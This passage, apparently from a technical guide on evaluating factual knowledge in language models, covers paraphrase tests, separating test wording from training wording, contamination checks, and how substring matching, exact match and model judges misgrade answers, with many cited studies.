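Most of the average loss came with direct rewording, and indirect reference added only about two points to it. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of up to five points, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The drops of around 14 points for Llama and Qwen are less likely to be due to chance.

GPT-4o's apparent improvement is doubtful. The paper's results by subject imply an average of 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%. The mismatch probably comes from the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on those questions, which are the only scores in the table that don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the results by subject are right, the two models together scored about 69% on the original questions, and each version of the rewording lowered that score by more than ten points.

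The drop in accuracy from the original to the indirect versions also varied by subject. It was 19.8 points in law and in ethics, but 2.1 points in history. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a sign that models had memorised the wording of questions available online. Faulty rewording could also explain it. The answer to a legal or moral question can depend on one detail, and the description of the method doesn't mention anyone checking that GPT-4o had preserved such details.

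A question that refers to its subject indirectly usually requires a second fact. To answer "Where was the author of *The Salt Ledger* born?", a model has to recall that Merrow wrote the book and that she was born in Lund. If it recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently, it will recall both only 81% of the time, even though its recall of her birthplace hasn't changed. An incorrect answer doesn't show which fact the model failed to recall.

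Indirect references are still useful, because people often ask about things without naming them. The tester should first ask "Who wrote *The Salt Ledger*?" and use the indirect question only if the model answers correctly. If the person is invented, the tester must also teach the model who wrote the book. Indirect questions should have a separate score for combining facts, since a model can know the person's birthplace and still fail to connect it with the book.

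### Why paraphrases need not have equal probabilities

Some researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to different wordings. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually report its negative logarithm:

−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the i-th token. A higher value means that the model found the sentence more surprising.

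Paraphrases often carry different amounts of information, as the chess questions do, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to assign them equal probabilities. *Apples to Apples?* makes this argument against an assumption it attributes to earlier work by Poelman and de Lhoneux, that a model that understands two paraphrases should assign them about equal probabilities. The argument is about whole texts, and the paper supports it with examples instead of measuring the information in each paraphrase. But the examples are enough to show that unequal probabilities are not in themselves a fault in the model.

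The objection applies most directly to scores based on the probability of a full sentence. Janeiro and colleagues, for instance, scored each multiple-choice option by its most likely paraphrase. An option with a short, common wording could score higher whether or not the model knows the fact.

The probabilities of an answer after different questions are only partly comparable. "In which Swedish city was Dalia Merrow born?" rules out Oslo, so an uncertain model should give "Lund" a higher probability than it would without the word "Swedish". After "Dalia Merrow was born in", some of the probability should go to years. A difference between these probabilities may therefore reflect the questions rather than how well the model knows the fact.

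Scores that only count correct or matching answers are less affected by wording, because they ignore how probable the question was. They can still change when a model is unsure. If "Lund" has a probability of 40% and "Malmö" 35%, a small shift caused by the wording can change the answer.

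## Separating test wording from training wording

A test question can show that a model has generalised only if the training text contained neither that wording nor anything close to it. For example, if a developer's training file includes the question about Dalia Merrow's passport and its answer, a correct answer to that question is no longer evidence that the model has integrated the fact rather than matched the surface wording.

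Deleting the exact test question from the training text is not enough. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" Without this question, the text could still contain a question about which city he grew up in, a French translation, or an ungrammatical version such as "Where Abraham Lincoln birth in?" If the test uses an invented person such as Merrow, the tester needs to search only the developer's own file.

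### New for one fact or new for all of them

A held-out phrasing may still follow a familiar template. For example, the training file may omit "What is Dalia Merrow's birthplace?" but include the same question about hundreds of other people. A correct answer then shows that the model can link a statement about Merrow to a question it was trained to answer about others. If the file doesn't use this template for anyone, the test is harder and closer to real use, and the model has to rely on the English it learned in earlier training.

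With the easier test, a developer could state half the birthplaces in training with one template and half with another, then test everyone with both. If a template worked less well for the people whose birthplaces had been stated with the other template, the developer could rule out the template's difficulty as the explanation.

Testers should group similar phrasings and assign each whole group to either training or testing. A random split of ParaRel could put one of two nearly identical templates in the training set and the other in the test set. Using different language models to write the training and test phrasings may also help, since a single model may choose the same synonyms for both.

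### Measuring overlap

The usual way to find shared wording is to cut a test item into short strings and search for each one in the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, uses strings of 50 characters and starts a new one at each word. The overlap is

η = (strings found in the training text) / (all strings in the test item)

The researchers call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty from 80% upwards.

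Strings of 50 characters are too long for most factual questions. "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" has only 28 characters, so the formula gives no result. A tester can use sequences of two or three words instead, but these have a different weakness. The table compares three phrasings with the training sentence "Dalia Merrow was born in Lund".

| Test phrasing | Three-word sequences shared | Single words shared, ignoring the name |
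|---|---|---|
| Dalia Merrow was born in the city of ___ | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Where was Dalia Merrow born? | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| What is Dalia Merrow's birthplace? | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Counting the single words each phrasing shares with the training wording distinguishes the second phrasing from the third, although the two look equally new when compared by three-word sequences. The second reuses "was" and "born", the words most likely to trigger a memorised sentence. The count is more informative if it leaves out the name, because nearly every phrasing has to mention Merrow.

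String searches also miss text that conveys the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used language models to find training items that set the same programming task as a test item or supplied the idea needed to solve it. They then applied published filtering methods to these pairs of training and test items. The best single method removed 6.5% of the pairs for one programming test and 0.3% for another. Programs can vary more than questions about a birthplace, so filters might do better on facts.

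Searches that accept near matches find some cases of contamination that exact-match searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test items that only a near-match search flagged as contaminated.

An ordinary contamination check looks for any training text that gives away an answer. In a paraphrase test, the training text has to state the fact, so a list of matches isn't enough, and the tester also needs to know how far each test phrasing is from the closest wording in training. A search by meaning can collect the sentences to compare, but it can't measure this difference in wording by itself, because paraphrases mean the same thing however differently they are worded.

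Training on some test items can also raise scores on others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, an open model, on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning test called MuSR, with worked answers. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training. Training on the most similar texts that did not duplicate a test problem barely changed the score. For facts, a tester can detect this kind of gain by asking about untaught controls in the same held-out phrasings.

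### Why varied training text helps the model but weakens the test

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They drew each sentence from about 50 templates. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them with the same kinds of question about the other half.

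This design teaches the model how to answer "What is the birth city of…?" without giving away the answers for the people in the test. Only exact answers counted as correct. The models' average accuracy depended heavily on how many versions of each biography were in their training data.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
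| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

The models that read one biography of each person had memorised it. As they read a biography, they predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. They also learned the answers to the training questions almost perfectly. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 repetitions of each biography solved the problem.

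To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer with no more than about 2% accuracy until the word just before it. The model had tied the employer to the earlier sentences, including the birth date and the university, instead of to the name. A question that gives only the name leaves out those sentences. The birth date always came right after the name, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

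After the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person, the classifiers predicted all six details almost perfectly before the biography stated any of them. Reordering helped more than rewording, probably because the model could no longer rely on a fixed order of details. Zucchet and colleagues, who adapted these biographies for their own experiments, also consider varied text essential for learning more than the wording.

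When some people had several varied biographies in the training data, accuracy also rose for people who had only one biography. A tester should therefore record how varied the whole training file is, even when each test fact appears in a single wording.

The timing of the questions also made a large difference. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into training from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the models first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Two models trained on the same single statement of a fact can therefore score very differently, depending on when they were trained on questions about other people.

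The study used one question for each kind of detail, so it tested whether models trained on statements could answer a question, but not whether they could handle several wordings of that question. Its results give developers good reason to train on many paraphrases, but each one they add leaves fewer wordings for a paraphrase test that differ much from the training text. A model trained on 50 ways of stating a birthplace may handle a fifty-first correctly because it has seen something very similar.

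The same difficulty affects the results of Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued the original training of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, while adding 120 invented passages. Some models received each passage ten times in the same words, at intervals of 100 training steps. Others received a paraphrase each time, and others received each passage only once.

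Each passage had 15 probes, or 1,800 in all. Each probe was a sentence with a short ending, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending. Five probes repeated sentences from the passage, five paraphrased those sentences, and five required combining facts from different parts of the passage. In one passage about a government of Mars, the planet "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". In the paraphrase, it "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership".

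The probability of the correct ending rose most for the original sentences, less for the paraphrases and least for the combinations. When the model had trained on paraphrased passages, the gap between the original sentences and the paraphrases almost disappeared.

The smaller gap could mean that varied text taught the model to use the facts more flexibly, but two features of the study make it weaker evidence of integration. GPT-4 wrote both the paraphrased passages and the paraphrased probes, so the probes may have resembled the training text. The original sentences also had less of an advantage, because the model no longer saw them ten times. The study measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a model would have written the correct ending.

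The timing of the test also affected the comparison. Identical repetitions produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe, but the model then forgot faster. By step 2,000, more than a thousand steps after the last passage, repetition and paraphrasing had led to similar performance. A tester who stopped right after the last passage would have concluded that repetition worked better, even for paraphrased probes.

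### When the training includes the test phrasings

Training on the test phrasings can produce a perfect score without any generalisation, as an experiment in *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) shows. The models in the experiment have an unusual kind of memory, a table in which they look up entries using the last few tokens of the text. Writing a fact into the table under "My favorite spice is" makes the answer available when the text ends with those words. A paraphrase retrieves the fact only if its ending leads to the same entries.

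Li wrote four facts into a small model, each under one phrasing, and tested five phrasings per fact. The model ranked the correct answer first for 10 of the 20 phrasings. Li describes all five phrasings as held out, but the paper's detailed results show that each set included the phrasing used to write the fact. Excluding those four, the model succeeded on 6 of 16 phrasings, or 38%.

Shared endings between the test and training wording explain many of the results. The model recalled a fact written under "Stark Industries headquarters is in" after "The Stark headquarters is in" but not after "Stark is based in". There were exceptions in both directions. "Stark HQ is in" has the same last two words as the trained phrasing, yet the model ranked 1,949 other tokens above the right one. The model did recall a fact written under "Globex office hours start at" after "Globex's day begins at", although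 only the last word is the same.

When Li wrote each fact under all five phrasings, the model got all 20 right, but the test no longer had any held-out phrasings. The table still matched endings, so the perfect score shows only that Li had written an entry for every ending in the test.

A larger comparison in the same paper has a similar problem. It used four rewordings of each of 16 facts, and the memory table answered 96.9% correctly. The best rival system, which searches a list of stored facts for the one most similar to the question, scored 75%. But the memory table had entries for every rewording the researcher anticipated, while the rival had each fact in only one form. The result shows that adding entries works when a developer can predict users' wording. Comparing how well the two systems handle unexpected wording would require phrasings that neither had stored.

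### Perfect recall of the trained wording

Models can also answer their training questions almost perfectly while failing on questions that use the same facts differently. Dai and colleagues trained six models on 1,000 facts at a time, each written as a question with its answer. The models scored between 97% and nearly 100% when asked the same questions again, but only 5% to 18% on questions that linked two of the facts, such as "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" The models had learned separately which protein is expressed in embryo and which drug targets that protein.

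These questions change the wording and also add a step, so the low scores don't show that new wording alone would make the models fail. Testing a plain rewording of each training question would have helped separate the two causes.

The models scored 77% to 98% on another kind of question. After learning that the protein ALB is a carrier for the drugs Acitretin and Propiolactone, they had to name a carrier for both. ALB was also the answer to both training questions, so a model that associated it with the two drug names could answer the new question without comparing the drugs' carriers.

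A language model processes text through a series of layers. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models had stored the facts in layers where the models could not use them for reasoning. The researchers copied the internal activity at the subject's name from one layer to another, without adding any information, and let the model finish its answer. Using the best pair of layers for each question raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on the linked biomedical questions from 8% to 44%.

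That figure is generous, because a question counted as recovered if any of the 784 pairs of layers in the 28-layer model produced the right answer. Copying activity from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 15%, but this control had 28 attempts per question. The difference in attempts probably explains part of the gap.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it did not search for the best layers during the test. The researchers trained models to make the activity at the subject's name in a middle layer resemble that in a later layer. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on linked questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6%, while recall of the training questions stayed near 99%. This supports the idea that some stored facts were hard to retrieve, but the model still failed on most of the linked questions.

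Learning to use a fact can also take longer than learning to repeat it. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained only on the facts behind a single linked question, it memorised them in about 11 passes through the training data. With the same training method, it needed about 17 passes to answer the linked question in the runs where it learned to do so reliably. By the end, it answered about a third of the linked questions. A tester who stops training as soon as recall is perfect may therefore record failures that a few more passes would have corrected.

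Rote learning can prepare a model to handle new phrasings. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. They wrote 20 prompts for each relation and kept ten for testing. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". This stage contained no ordinary wording for the model to match.

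The researchers then trained the model for one pass over 50 of the facts, using one normal prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Afterward, the model answered the ten unseen prompts correctly 76% of the time, and the average probability of the correct answer on those prompts had risen from zero to 17%. That probability did not rise for prompts about a different relation, so the model had learned more than a general association between the two names.

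More repetition in the first stage led to better results on new wording. The table shows accuracy for the authorship facts after a second stage that used one prompt and 50 facts.

| Passes in the rote stage | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Recall of the trained wording was already perfect after six passes, but four more passes raised accuracy on unseen prompts by nine points. Perfect recall is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do on other wordings.

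These results seem to conflict with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could not use facts they had memorised from a single biography. The format of the training text may explain part of the difference. In the rote stage, every answer came almost directly after the subject's name, as birth dates did in the biographies. Wu and colleagues also started with a model that had already learned how people ask about mothers and authors, and they taught it far fewer facts.

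One training pass with a single ordinary prompt changed the results on ten other prompts, so a tester should record any training that follows the teaching of the facts. If a developer teaches facts and then trains the model on general questions and answers, a paraphrase test measures the effect of both stages.

### Reporting three scores

Testers should report accuracy separately for the trained wording, near paraphrases and distant paraphrases, because an average over all phrasings can hide the difference between remembering the training text and generalising from it. In the Merrow example, the trained wording is "Dalia Merrow was born in ___". A near paraphrase keeps the key word "born", as in "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" A distant paraphrase, such as "What is Dalia Merrow's birthplace?", shares almost nothing with the training sentence except the name.

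Li's results show that the average can hide details. Here, a near paraphrase is one that shares at least its last two words with the trained phrasing, because the memory table depends on endings.

| Wording | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Trained | 4 of 4 |
| Near | 4 of 7 |
| Distant | 2 of 9 |
| All | 10 of 20 |

The overall figure of 50% doesn't describe any of the three groups well. But with so few phrasings, the difference between the near and distant groups could be due to chance, and it depends on a grouping made after the results were known. In a planned test, the tester should choose the measure of distance and the dividing line before asking the model anything.

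The best way to measure the distance between a test wording and a training wording depends on how the model learned the fact. Comparing endings makes sense for a table that looks up endings, while comparing words or sentence structure may suit ordinary training better. If the training file contains several wordings, the tester should compare each test wording with the closest one, because a wording far from the first training sentence may be nearly identical to the fifth.

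Distant phrasings may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training, such as awkward grammar. A tester can check this by training another copy of the model on the same kind of fact in the distant wording. If that copy also fails on that wording, the phrasing itself is probably the cause.

Test sets should also avoid changing the wording and the subject matter together. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, generated their training questions from fixed grammatical rules, which made the language very regular. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase some of the test questions, but these came from philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which they had left out of training. Comparing the rephrased questions with their original versions isolates the effect of the wording, since training-style questions from other fields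 would differ in subject too.

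## Where substring matching misgrades answers

Substring matching, one of the simplest ways to grade a model's answers, accepts any answer that contains the reference answer as a string of characters.

Suppose the model completes "Dalia Merrow was born in" with "Lund", but answers the passport question with a paragraph about her life. The paragraph may mention Lund for some other reason, or give the right city in a spelling the grader doesn't recognise. Either way, how the model writes can change its score even if its knowledge is the same.

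### How the search works

The method takes only a few lines of code:

1. List the accepted answers for the fact: the reference answer and its aliases, which are other names for the same thing.
2. Clean up the accepted answers and the model's reply in the same way, usually by changing capitals to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces.
3. Search the reply for each accepted answer.
4. Mark the reply correct if the search finds at least one of them.

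After clean-up, "Dalia Merrow was born in Lund, Sweden." becomes "dalia merrow was born in lund sweden". This contains "lund", so the reply passes.

Substring matching is popular because it needs almost no compute, grades the same answer the same way every time and works on full-sentence answers. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, note that newer test sets for knowledge editing favour it.

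An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows why a grading rule needs to handle answers given in full sentences. They gave ordinary GPT-2, without their memory modules, prompts that already stated each of 50 invented facts, and then asked about the fact. The reply contained the correct answer as a whole word or phrase in 49 cases. Exact match, which requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer, accepted only 2, and a rule requiring the reply to begin with the answer accepted 5. For example, exact match rejected "In 1380." because the reference answer was "1380".

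The figure of 49 doesn't measure accuracy either, because the prompt contained the answer and GPT-2 could have passed by repeating part of the prompt without answering the question.

A grader that rejects fewer correct answers usually also accepts some wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A containment rule rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

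### Wrong answers that pass

The search matches characters without checking word boundaries or meaning. If the model replies "Any guess would be a blunder", the search finds "lund" inside "blunder" and accepts the reply.

Short aliases make false matches more likely. MQuAKE, one of the test sets that Pohl and colleagues used, accepts "UK" as an answer for the United Kingdom. A grader that ignores case will also find "uk" in "Ukraine", a plausible wrong answer to a question about citizenship.

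Cleaning up the text before matching can cause a worse error. Some testers remove common words such as "the" and "who". If the correct answer is the band The Who, this leaves an empty string, which a simple search finds in every reply, so every reply is marked correct.

A reply can pass because it contains the right word, even if the model isn't giving that word as its answer, as in "Not Lund" or "She studied in Lund but was born in Malmö". The second reply is a particular problem for a paraphrase test, because a model that has only associated Merrow with Lund might well produce it.

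A model can also pass by naming many cities. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) labels a reply "overinclusive-invalid" if it contains the correct answer but adds a false or unsupported claim. Suppose people's birthplaces are spread evenly over 50 cities. A model that names ten of them at random will include the right one 20% of the time, compared with 2% for a single guess. Rephrasing the question won't reveal the guessing if the model repeats the same list each time.

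Sometimes a reply matches only because it repeats words from the question. A tester might write "Dalia Merrow studied at Lund University. Where was she born?", where the correct answer is Lund. If the model replies "I only know that she studied at Lund University", the search finds "Lund" and accepts the reply, even though it gives no birthplace.

Training can make these errors more common. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which one component chose between candidate answers. The researchers trained this component on candidates labeled by substring matching, and it learned to prefer long answers that named several things. Under a stricter grading rule, the system's score on one test fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while competing systems' scores changed by only a few points.

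Checking answer length would have revealed the problem, because the system had 435 "correct" answers of more than six words, compared with 32 for a plain model. A developer who uses substring matching to reward a model during training should therefore use a stricter grader for the paraphrase test and compare the length of the model's answers before and after training.

### Right answers that fail

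The search rejects a correct answer if it is written in a way that the tester did not list. Common causes include:

- Numbers and dates: the reference is "6" and the model writes "six", or the reference is "1997-06-26" and the model writes "26 June 1997".
- Spelling: the model writes "Malmo" for "Malmö".
- Missing aliases: Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, give the example of "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots".
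- Translated names: the reference is "Gothenburg" and the model writes "Göteborg", the city's Swedish name.
- Grammar: in a Russian example from *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a reply correctly named Brazil and Portugal, but the names had different endings from those in the reference answers.

Substring matching can misgrade answers frequently. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) taught Llama 3 8B the contents of about 800 documents by training it to respond without a document as it would with the document in its prompt. They then asked it 1,000 questions about each of four kinds of text and graded the replies with both substring matching and a model judge (a language model used as the grader).

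| Source of the questions | Substring matching | Model judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 59.1% | 86.1% | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia | 75.6% | 94.4% | 18.8 |
| Reddit | 62.1% | 79.5% | 17.4 |
| New York Times | 79.6% | 93.6% | 14.0 |
| Average | 69.1% | 88.4% | 19.3 |

Most of the gap probably comes from correct answers that the search rejected. The researchers checked 1,000 of the judge's grades by hand and found only 2.2% clearly wrong, and in nearly all of those cases the judge had rejected a correct answer. The reference answers were copied from the documents, so a model that had learned a fact but stated it in its own words could easily fail the search.

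The errors also distorted a comparison between methods. When the trained model received relevant documents with each question, its average rose from 88.4% to 90.0% according to the judge, but from 69.1% to 78.1% according to substring matching. Kujanpää and colleagues point out that a model given the document can copy its exact wording. A paraphrase test could have a similar bias, since a model that repeats its training sentence word for word is more likely to match the reference than one that rephrases it.

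### Searching in both directions

A reference answer can also be longer than it needs to be. One of the reference answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment is "the province of Elmark", so ordinary substring matching would reject the reply "Elmark". Two-way matching solves this by also accepting a reply that is contained in a reference answer.

The reverse search creates new false acceptances. It accepts "Sweden" when the reference is "Lund, Sweden", and "13" when the reference is "1380". It also accepts an empty reply unless a separate rule rejects it.

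In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Llama 3.2 3B: the original, one trained with their own method, CorVer, and one trained with a rival method, FSPO. They then regraded the answers to 35,821 questions from three test sets without the reverse search, to measure how much it had affected their results.

| Version | Two-way matching | One-way matching | Answers accepted only by the reverse search |
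|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.68% | 36.20% | 457 |
| FSPO | 40.60% | 39.36% | 432 |
| CorVer | 45.98% | 45.67% | 132 |

The ranking stayed the same, but CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points, so the reverse search had helped the weaker versions more. The paper doesn't report how many of the answers accepted by the reverse search were right, so the one-way scores are stricter but not necessarily more accurate. A tester can avoid choosing between one-way and two-way matching by keeping reference answers short and listing longer forms as aliases.

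### Two hundred cases checked by hand

Pohl and colleagues studied how substring matching affects comparisons between editors, which are methods of knowledge editing. They tested four editors on two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL:

- MEMIT calculates changes to the model's weights.
- LoRA trains a small set of additional weights.
- The in-context editor puts the new facts in the prompt and leaves the weights alone.
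- The context retriever also uses the prompt, but includes only the four facts most similar to the question.

The researchers took 2,048 examples from each of four test sets and had the edited models write 64 tokens in response to each prompt, so they could see how the score changed with the length of the reply. For 200 examples, people also judged whether the first answer in each reply was correct.

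The sample overrepresents late matches by design. In 150 of the 200 examples, at least one editor produced its first match in the second half of the reply. Such cases are a small minority in the test sets, so the sample shows how the errors arise but not how common they are overall.

In the sample, substring matching rejected few correct answers when replies had at least ten tokens. It accepted more wrong answers as replies got longer, particularly beyond about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, its grades matched the human grades for 88% to 92% of answers, depending on the test set.

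False acceptances affected some editors more than others. With GPT-J, longer replies improved the context retriever's score relative to the in-context editor's, and the hand check suggests this was because the context retriever produced more accidental matches. Pohl and colleagues suspected that its text was more varied and so more likely to include the expected answer by chance. Its text was more varied on most of the test sets but not on MQuAKE, where it also had more false acceptances, so the cause remains unclear.

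One example began with the unfinished sentence "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was "Rome". The model continued with "the Italian Parliament", which was close, since the Parliament is in Rome. After several sentences about the Italian politician's career, it wrote that he was born in Rome. The search accepted the reply because of this sentence, even though De Gasperi was actually born in Pieve Tesino, in northern Italy.

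In another example, the question was about the main mineral in lithium batteries. The model first answered "Lithium", but the search for "lithium" was case-sensitive and missed it. The reply passed only because the model later mentioned "lithium salts". With a shorter limit on the reply, the grader would have marked the correct answer wrong.

### The same editors scored three ways

Pohl and colleagues also scored the same editors in three ways. Substring matching checked whether the expected answer appeared in the first 20 tokens of each reply. Token scoring measured the share of the expected answer's tokens that the model ranked first. A probability comparison checked whether the model gave the expected answer a higher probability than a specified alternative. The table shows the results for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits made at a time.

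| Editor | Substring matching | Token scoring | Probability comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 51.1% | 39.1% | 79.4% |
| Context retriever | 50.5% | 36.5% | 80.0% |
| MEMIT | 46.2% | 31.2% | 86.6% |
| LoRA | 44.2% | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| No editing | 20.0% | 9.5% | 61.4% |

MEMIT ranked first of the four editors by probability comparison, third by substring matching and last by token scoring. Its three rankings were the same on GPT-2 XL. A paper that reported only the probability comparison, the standard method for CounterFact, would have named MEMIT the best editor.

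The probability comparison is an easier test in one respect. After an edit from Lund to Oslo, a model passes if it assigns "Oslo" a higher probability than "Lund", even if it would write "Malmö". The three methods therefore measure partly different things, so grading errors don't account for all of the change in ranking.

The ranking also changed on other test sets. On MQuAKE, the in-context editor beat the context retriever with token scoring but lost to it with substring matching. On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J had the lowest score with token scoring (35.3%) and the highest with substring matching (54.3%). RippleEdits includes questions that check whether a model has kept its old knowledge, which an unedited model passes by design.

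### Repairs for false acceptances

Four common repairs make the search stricter by matching only whole words, rejecting long replies, grading only the first answer, or rejecting replies with more than one answer. The table shows how each one grades eight invented replies about Merrow's birthplace. The last three columns each add one of the other rules to the whole-word search.

| Reply | Correct? | Plain search | Whole words | At most five words | First city only | No second city |
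|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any guess would be a blunder. | No | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Not Lund. | No | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| She studied in Lund but was born in Malmö. | No | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A list of ten cities, with Lund third | No | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| She went to Lund University. | No | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
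| Dalia Merrow was born in Lund. | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| She was born in Lund, near Malmö. | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Not Malmö but Lund. | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Searching for whole words is the safest fix, because it removes accidental matches inside words such as "blunder" and "Ukraine" and rarely rejects a correct answer in English. The tester still has to define carefully what counts as a word. Gao and colleagues' search treats only unaccented letters and digits as parts of a word, so it would find "Lund" in the Swedish surname "Lundén". In languages that add endings to names, whole-word search can also reject correct answers that a substring search would accept.

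Limiting the length of replies removes many accidental matches but also rejects correct full sentences, which substring matching is meant to allow. Cutting long replies short instead of rejecting them keeps those correct answers, if they come early enough. Older models such as GPT-2 often answer and then continue with unrelated text, so Gao and colleagues graded only the text before the first line break.

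Grading only the first answer works well for rambling replies. Pohl and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 XL had to complete "Running Mates premieres on", with "CBS" as the expected answer. The model wrote "HBO", then several unrelated sentences, and finally that Running Mates debuted on CBS. Substring matching would accept this reply because it contains "CBS", while grading only the first answer would reject it.

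A grader that checks only the first answer has to locate it correctly. *Don't Pick a Winner* asked models for possible answers separated by vertical bars, with the most likely one first, and graded only the text before the first bar. Llama 3.1 8B often put a drug's name before the bar and the requested dose after it. It scored 14.0 on one test under this rule and 27.5 when the grader searched the whole answer. Qwen, the other model in the study, used the bar much less often, so the rule penalised Llama mainly for its format.

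To reject replies with more than one answer, the grader has to recognise answers other than the correct one. A tester can search each reply for every birthplace in the test, but this will miss any city that isn't one of them. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, whose questions each have several correct answers, split a reply into items and calculate the share that are correct. By that measure, the list of ten cities would score 10% for precision, since only Lund is correct.

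None of these repairs catches "Not Lund" or "She went to Lund University". The tester can prevent many matches like the second by checking whether each question contains an accepted answer before using it. Rejecting any answer that contains "not" would catch the first, but would also reject the correct answer "Not Malmö but Lund". Telling "Not Lund" from "Not Malmö but Lund" requires a grader that can interpret the sentence, such as a person or a model judge.

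### Repairs for false rejections

A stricter search still marks correct answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. Adding aliases helps, but the tester has to think of them, and each one is another string the search can match by accident. If the tester adds "6" as an alias for "six", a plain search will match it in "1956". A whole-word search avoids that error but will still match the "6" in "6 May".

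Approximate matching accepts small differences in spelling. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of word translation in many languages, treats a reply as a form of the correct word if the two strings are at least 75% similar. A common measure of similarity is

2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings. This works for many word endings but is risky for names and dates. "1380" and "1389" share three characters out of four, so their similarity is 2 × 3 / 8, or exactly 75%, and the wrong year passes. "Gothenburg" and "Göteborg" are only 67% similar, so the correct translation fails.

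Different kinds of answers need different rules. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) assigns each question a rule before testing any model. Years must match exactly, percentages may differ slightly to allow for rounding, and names must match one of a list of accepted forms. The researchers also ran the rules on the reference answers first, which is an easy way to find a rule that rejects its own reference answer.

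Asking the model to put a short final answer in a marked place reduces both kinds of error, because the grader no longer has to search the surrounding text. Fan and colleagues did this and also accepted listed aliases. On a sample of 300 questions, a model judge scored the three versions of Llama only 0.3 to 2.0 points higher than two-way substring matching did. Kujanpää and colleagues found a 19-point gap, but with different questions and judges. Part of the agreement between Fan and colleagues' judge and substring matching could also come from false acceptances and false rejections that cancelled out.

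In a paraphrase test, the tester should check a sample of accepted and rejected replies to each phrasing by hand. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers to "Where was Dalia Merrow born?" but 15% of correct answers to the passport question, a model that knows every birthplace will still score 13 points lower on the second wording.

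## Exact match, answer probabilities and model judges

Testers have four common alternatives to searching each reply for a string. These methods measure different things, so they produce different errors.

| Grader | What it looks at | What earns credit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole reply | The reply equals a listed answer | Rejects correct sentences |
| Probability comparison | The probabilities of two chosen answers | The new answer is more probable than the old one | Accepts an answer the model would not give |
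| Token matching | The model's top choice for each token of the correct answer | The share of tokens it predicts | Rewards finishing an answer the model would not have started |
| Model judge | Question, reference answer and reply | A second model decides that the reply is correct | Rejects correct answers that the reference leaves out |

### Exact match

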